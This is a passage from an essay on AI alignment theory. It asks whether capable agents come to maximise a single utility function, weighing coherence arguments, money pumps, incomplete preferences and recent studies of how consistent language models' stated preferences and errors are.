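The recipe might equally have come from many small plans. One cook may have washed the root to make it less bitter, and another may have let it stand because she expected it to keep better. Neither planned the whole recipe, and the second may have been wrong about why her change helped. Cultural learning would then have spread the planning over many people and generations. Nobody recorded how the recipe arose, so we can't tell how much of it came from planning and how much from luck and copying.

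A cook who copies the recipe doesn't have to plan the part she understands least, but she still has to plan the rest of the meal. She has to start early enough for the solids to stand, fit the washing around her other work, and find something else to use if the grater breaks.

In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further and argues that people learn ways of thinking, as well as techniques, from one another. Reading is the clearest example, since writing is too recent for people to have evolved a special ability to read. Heyes thinks that even the ability to imitate is largely learned from others. The view that long-term planning is a set of customs implies that planning is learned this way too. If so, an AI could learn to plan from human writing. It could also learn techniques that people developed by planning, and use them without planning much itself.

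Copying inherited techniques might let an AI do much of what people do, because most of what people do in a day has been done before. But inherited techniques can fail when circumstances change. Henrich describes how the Portuguese took manioc from South America to Africa without the methods for making it safe, and centuries later it was still poisoning people there. Neither copying nor the foresight of individual cooks had fully solved the problem. Chemists can now measure the cyanide left by different methods and choose the one that leaves least, which is planning with a world model that none of them could have built alone.

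## Whether capable agents come to act on one consistent set of preferences

A person can plan every task well and still want things on Tuesday that conflict with what she wanted on Monday. Many alignment writers have expected capable AI, by contrast, to end up maximising a single utility function, because they think an agent with conflicting preferences keeps losing things it values. Their case combines a theorem about consistent preferences with an argument about losing money.

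### The theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, called axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
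2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest risk of it.

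The numbers come from the agent's own choices. The driver on her way to the doctor gave 10 to arriving on time and 0 to missing the appointment. To find her number for arriving late, we can offer her a gamble between those two outcomes and adjust the odds until she finds it as good as being late for certain. If that happens at a 70% chance of arriving on time, being late is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Independence then lets us replace "late" with this gamble in any more complicated choice. The 10 and the 0 are arbitrary, but once she has picked them, the 7 follows from her choice between the gamble and being late.

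The theorem doesn't imply that any real agent satisfies the axioms. For that, alignment writers have usually relied on the money pump.

### Paying to go in circles

Take the farmer who picks the coast over the mountains, the mountains over the city, and the city over the coast. She holds a ticket to the coast. For $1, a travel agent offers to swap it for a ticket to the city, and she agrees because she prefers the city. For another dollar she swaps the city for the mountains, and for a third she swaps the mountains for the coast. She now has the ticket she began with and is $3 poorer. If her preferences stay the same, she will make the same three trades again.

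An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money even if nobody sets out to cheat it. For example, a factory whose managers favor the sales staff one month and the production staff the next may have to refit its machines each time. If each refit costs $10,000, a year of alternating costs $120,000.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examines several theorems cited to support the argument that a very capable agent would avoid sure losses and so would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Thornley found none that proves an agent must maximise expected utility or else be open to sure losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't involve losses at all. According to Thornley, the argument seems to go back to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro.

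A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%, she might pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that returns $1 if it doesn't. She would then have paid $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. This shows only that her probabilities should add up to 100%, and doesn't limit what she may want. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding losses with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

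A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* takes a different view of the same list. He agrees that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not really about avoiding losses, but thinks the Dutch book and complete class results are. He expects real systems to come under pressure toward the kind of maximising those results describe, in which the agent supplies its own probabilities. Thornley's point about completeness applies here too. If an agent can leave some options unranked without losing anything, the need to avoid losses does not push it toward this kind of maximising.

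### Leaving some options unranked

Having no ranking of two options is different from being indifferent between them, and you can tell which is the case by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will take whichever pile gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

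She is open to a money pump as well. Suppose she owns the egg and the dollar. She swaps both for the album, which she doesn't think is worse, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, which she doesn't think is worse than the album. She has lost a dollar for nothing. Unlike the farmer, she had no preference for making either swap. Thornley suggests that she never take anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she would refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

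He also proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her definite preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can think ahead. She would go on to the second trade only if it left her with at least one option no worse than anything she could have had at the first. So the rule always allows at least one option, and that option can't be worse than one the rule forbids. If she doesn't know which trades are coming, she may lose money, but Thornley would blame her ignorance, not her preferences.

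Sami Petersen and Adam Bales have also worked on agents that leave some options unranked and still avoid sure losses. Whether such agents can avoid them matters for all four axioms, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book of money pumps assumes completeness in its arguments for the other three. One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that Thornley would have to argue harder against completeness and against other ways of setting up sure losses. That seems right if the aim is to show that capable agents won't have complete preferences, but Thornley aims only to show that nobody has given a good reason to think they must.

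Oddly, under this rule the woman's apparent preference depends on her earlier choices. Once she has taken the album, she acts as if she preferred it to the egg. If she had started with the album and a dollar and swapped them for the egg, she would have acted as if she preferred the egg. Somebody who saw only one of these histories could easily fit a utility function to it, but that function would not fit the other.

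### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah argues that even if all capable agents maximise a utility function, we can't infer from this what they will do, because every behaviour maximises some such function, as with the creature that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the function has to rate the agent's whole history above every other, not just score each move. An agent that earned a point for each correct move might make a wrong move if that let it keep playing and collect more points.

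The farmer can be a maximiser in this sense if what she most wants is to change her ticket three times and pay $3. People do pay to end up where they started. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who flies from Chicago to Lisbon, then to Rome and back to Chicago. She has paid for three tickets, but she wouldn't worry that the airline had pumped her for money, because she wanted the trip. We can call the farmer's three swaps a loss only if we already know that she cares about the holiday and the money and not about the swapping.

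Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* is hard to fault as logic, and even *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, written against it, accepts that it is technically sound. A rule that excludes silly utility functions would be useful, but a commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried several and gave up on each. The rule can't require the function to be simple, because human values aren't. It can't require the function to concern only the present state of the world, because people care about the past and would prevent old suffering if they could. Nor can it require the function to make sense to humans, since an AI that worked out the values of an octopus might arrive at something very strange.

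In practice, we can get round this by fitting a utility function to some of an agent's choices and checking whether it predicts the rest. Shah's made-up functions fail this test because nobody can write them down until the agent has finished acting. We learn something from a function that passes, even if we can't say in general what makes a function reasonable.

### Would a capable agent repair itself?

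Katja Grace, who wrote the reply to Shah for AI Impacts, doesn't dispute that consistency is compatible with any behaviour, but she argues that the arguments still imply a force toward goal-directed behaviour. An agent that notices it is wasting money has a reason to stop, perhaps by changing the preferences that cause the waste. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* adds that this pressure probably grows with ability. People are under some of this pressure and have become only partly consistent, so a human-level AI might be about as consistent as people are, and a much more capable one might be almost fully consistent.

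This is plausible for waste that the agent notices and minds. But, as with the factory's conflicting goals, it doesn't determine which preference should change. The farmer can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences. Each reversal saves her the same $3, but her favourite becomes the coast, the mountains or the city depending on which preference she reverses. An easier remedy is to keep all three preferences and stop paying for swaps that lead back to where she started. Most people who noticed what the travel agent was doing would do this without deciding where they would rather go.

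A capable agent would probably stop losing money in obvious ways. It might do so by adopting one utility function, following a rule like Thornley's, or learning to recognise people who would exploit its preferences.

### How consistent people are

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people systematically break the axioms, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. In a well-known problem of the kind they used, people choose first between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many take the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. But the second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of getting nothing mixed into both options (a quarter of 80% is 20%), so the independence axiom requires people to choose the same way both times.

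People can also contradict themselves when they are asked to price options instead of choosing between them. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported such preference reversals. Suppose someone would rather have a 90% chance of $10 than a 10% chance of $90, but prices the first gamble at $8 and the second at $12. A trader could sell her the second for $12, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for $8. She would have lost $4 and would hold neither gamble. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2003) found that even arbitrary numbers could shift the prices people put on things, which makes it hard to say which price a person's utility function should contain.

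None of this stops people from building bridges or running hospitals. A high score for consistency on one test also doesn't show that a system is very capable. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), an economist's review, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. The standard index of consistency is 1 if some utility function could explain all the choices. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, higher than people score in similar experiments, though it was far less capable than people at most things. With only two goods and a limited number of budgets, it may have had few chances to contradict itself.

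### What language models say they prefer

The best-known evidence that AI is becoming more consistent comes from a much larger test in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of 500 possible states of the world, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and checked for circular preferences like the farmer's. Random choices would be circular for a quarter of all groups of three states, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

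The researchers also fitted a utility function to each model's choices and tested it on choices they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models' ratings of gambles were also closer to the probability-weighted average of their ratings of the prizes, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

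Critics pointed out that some models often picked whichever option came first. The researchers had shown each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, and they think a model that always picks the first option is expressing indifference. That may be so, but a model that has no ranking of the options, not even as equals, might answer the same way, and a forced choice can't distinguish the two cases.

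Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices stay consistent as one option improves. They took statements from an existing set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these ladders and had models compare every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. As a statement improves, a consistent model should never choose it less often than before. Averaged over 16 model set-ups, this held for only 59.5% of the sequences. The best set-up, Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time, which shows that they understood the ladders.

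The researchers acknowledge that the test is severe. Each sequence has six steps, and one small dip anywhere counts as a failure. If dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at only about one step in twelve. The models' choices mostly followed the ladders upward. So the models have something like preferences, with many local contradictions, which is fairly close to what Mazeika and colleagues found.

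The disagreement about size is sharper. With reasoning off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed on 25% of sequences, the middle one on 54% and the full-size one on 41%. Reasoning raised all three by between 17 and 33 percentage points, more than the 16-point gap between the smallest and full-size versions. But GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly on the four axioms and also found that those that reasoned before answering complied more. Given a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, a reasoning model nearly always took whichever was worth more on average.

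Choosing the option with the higher expected value may depend more on knowing how to calculate it than on having consistent preferences. A model can learn that calculation from economics textbooks. But when Tak and colleagues' prompt told the model to feel afraid, it readily stopped choosing this way and almost never gambled, however good the odds.

### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that the contradictions come from models having more than one ranking. If a model applied a single ranking with random slips, and chose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The seven models they tested broke this rule too often for slips to explain. For example, in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice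 a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Several consistent rankings can produce this between them. Suppose a model draws at random on three:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. So the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, which forms a circle even though none of the rankings is circular. Majority votes in an election can form the same kind of circle. Chawla and colleagues think language models may resemble an electorate because they learn from text by millions of people who disagree. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking.

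It is less clear that the rankings always reflect values. The models were also asked which of two US cities was larger, and fitting the answers of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, took the equivalent of almost five rankings. City populations have a right answer, so the extra rankings look more like confusion. For Gemma 4 31B, the largest Gemma model in the study, one ranking was enough to fit the answers about car dilemmas, and one was enough for cities, but jokes took about three. Perhaps the model had settled preferences about whom to save but not about what was funny.

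These results fit those of Mazeika and colleagues better than they seem to. A model can avoid circular preferences and still break the much stricter 70% rule. The models Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small.

### From stated preferences to action

A model might give perfectly consistent answers that have little to do with what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first replicated the earlier result, with utility functions fitted to seven models predicting 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to translate or to write essays, grant abstracts and reports, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked highly in some cases and low in others.

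If the rankings worked as goals, the models should have done better work for the outcomes they ranked higher. Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for picked the work for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges picked their work 76.8% of the time when they had simply been urged to make an effort. Work done for a plainly harmful cause was worse than work done for no cause, so the promised outcome did sometimes affect quality. Training to avoid harm could explain that without any general ranking of outcomes.

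A person could behave like this. A good translator may care a great deal which charity gets the prize money and still translate every text as well as she can. But if her preferences never affected anything except her answers to questions about them, we would begin to doubt that they were preferences. This experiment is the strongest reason to be careful with Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that language models have value systems that guide what they do. Their museum question doesn't settle the matter, because naming a painting is still only answering a question.

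Models aren't consistent in their beliefs either. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of related stock market events and calculated how much a gambler could be sure of winning by betting against them. They found substantial inconsistency, and irrelevant details in the question could make it ten times worse. An agent with one utility function but unstable probabilities would still act inconsistently, because both determine which action scores highest.

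### A "hot mess" of errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at mistakes instead of preferences. They asked whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or differently each time. Statisticians divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". If the right answer is 10 and a model outputs 12 half the time and 14 the other half, its average is 13, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is 10%.

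Researchers put each question to models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency between attempts, even when comparing attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models had a smaller share of this kind of error on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share stayed level or rose with size. The researchers concluded that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

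*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. If a better model cuts the squared bias in the example from 9 to 0.1 and the variance from 1 to 0.9, its total error falls from 10 to 1, but its error-incoherence rises from 10% to 90%. The model is now much more reliable but, by this measure, much less coherent. A rock is perfectly coherent by the same measure, because it always does the same thing. The critic also thinks that coherence held steady or improved with size in most of the experiments. In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of this, accepted that the write-up had overstated what the results meant for alignment, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name.

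The finding about length holds up better than the one about size, but its meaning is uncertain. Questions that take longer to reason about may have more answers that look plausible. Scattered errors are also compatible with a steady goal, just as a poor archer's arrows can land all around the target even though she aims at the same spot each time.

A more useful point from Hägele and colleagues is that scatter grows because small errors add up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several attempts reduced the scatter, but an agent acting in the world can seldom undo its actions and try again. Planners, however, are good at correcting errors as they go. A driver who misses her turn works out a new route, so her errors stop adding up. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones often finish software jobs that would take a person a day, which they could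 hardly do if every error carried them further off course. This is evidence that they can keep to one goal throughout such a job, but it doesn't show whether their goals are consistent from one job to the next.

### Description, ideal or destination

A utility function is wrong in detail as a description of people, but it is often an adequate approximation. Economists still use it partly because the alternatives are harder to work with mathematically.

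Some instead defend a consistent set of preferences as an ideal, a theory of what people could consistently value if they thought it over. But somebody has to decide which inconsistencies are mistakes. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* says that he loves his children and likes chocolate, but at any given moment is more likely to be fed up with his children than with chocolate. An AI that acted on his most consistent preference would bring him chocolate. He would want it to know that his children matter more, but it couldn't learn that from any rule of consistency.

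More plausibly, capable agents come close to behaving as a utility function describes, at least in some areas. Reasoning models nearly maximise expected value when they are given the odds and prizes, but they still fall some way short across the full range of things they might be asked to compare. The evidence that size alone brings models closer is disputed, and it isn't clear that their stated preferences drive what they do.

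Developers may deliberately make AI more consistent rather than wait for it to repair itself. Andrews proposes measuring how far a model's answers depart from the axioms and penalising it for those departures during training. Nobody has to judge which answers are right, because the answers only have to agree with one another. For the same reason, this training can't make the model's goals good, and Andrews notes that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible goals.

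He would also apply the test within one role at a time, because there is no obvious reason why a model playing a weather forecaster should agree with the same model playing an investor. If developers follow this advice, they could produce a system that is very consistent within each of a thousand jobs but has no single set of preferences across them. Consistency within each job would be enough for human-level work, as it is for people. The usual worry about AI and power could also arise within any one of those jobs, since Carlsmith's argument doesn't require the agent to maximise one function everywhere.
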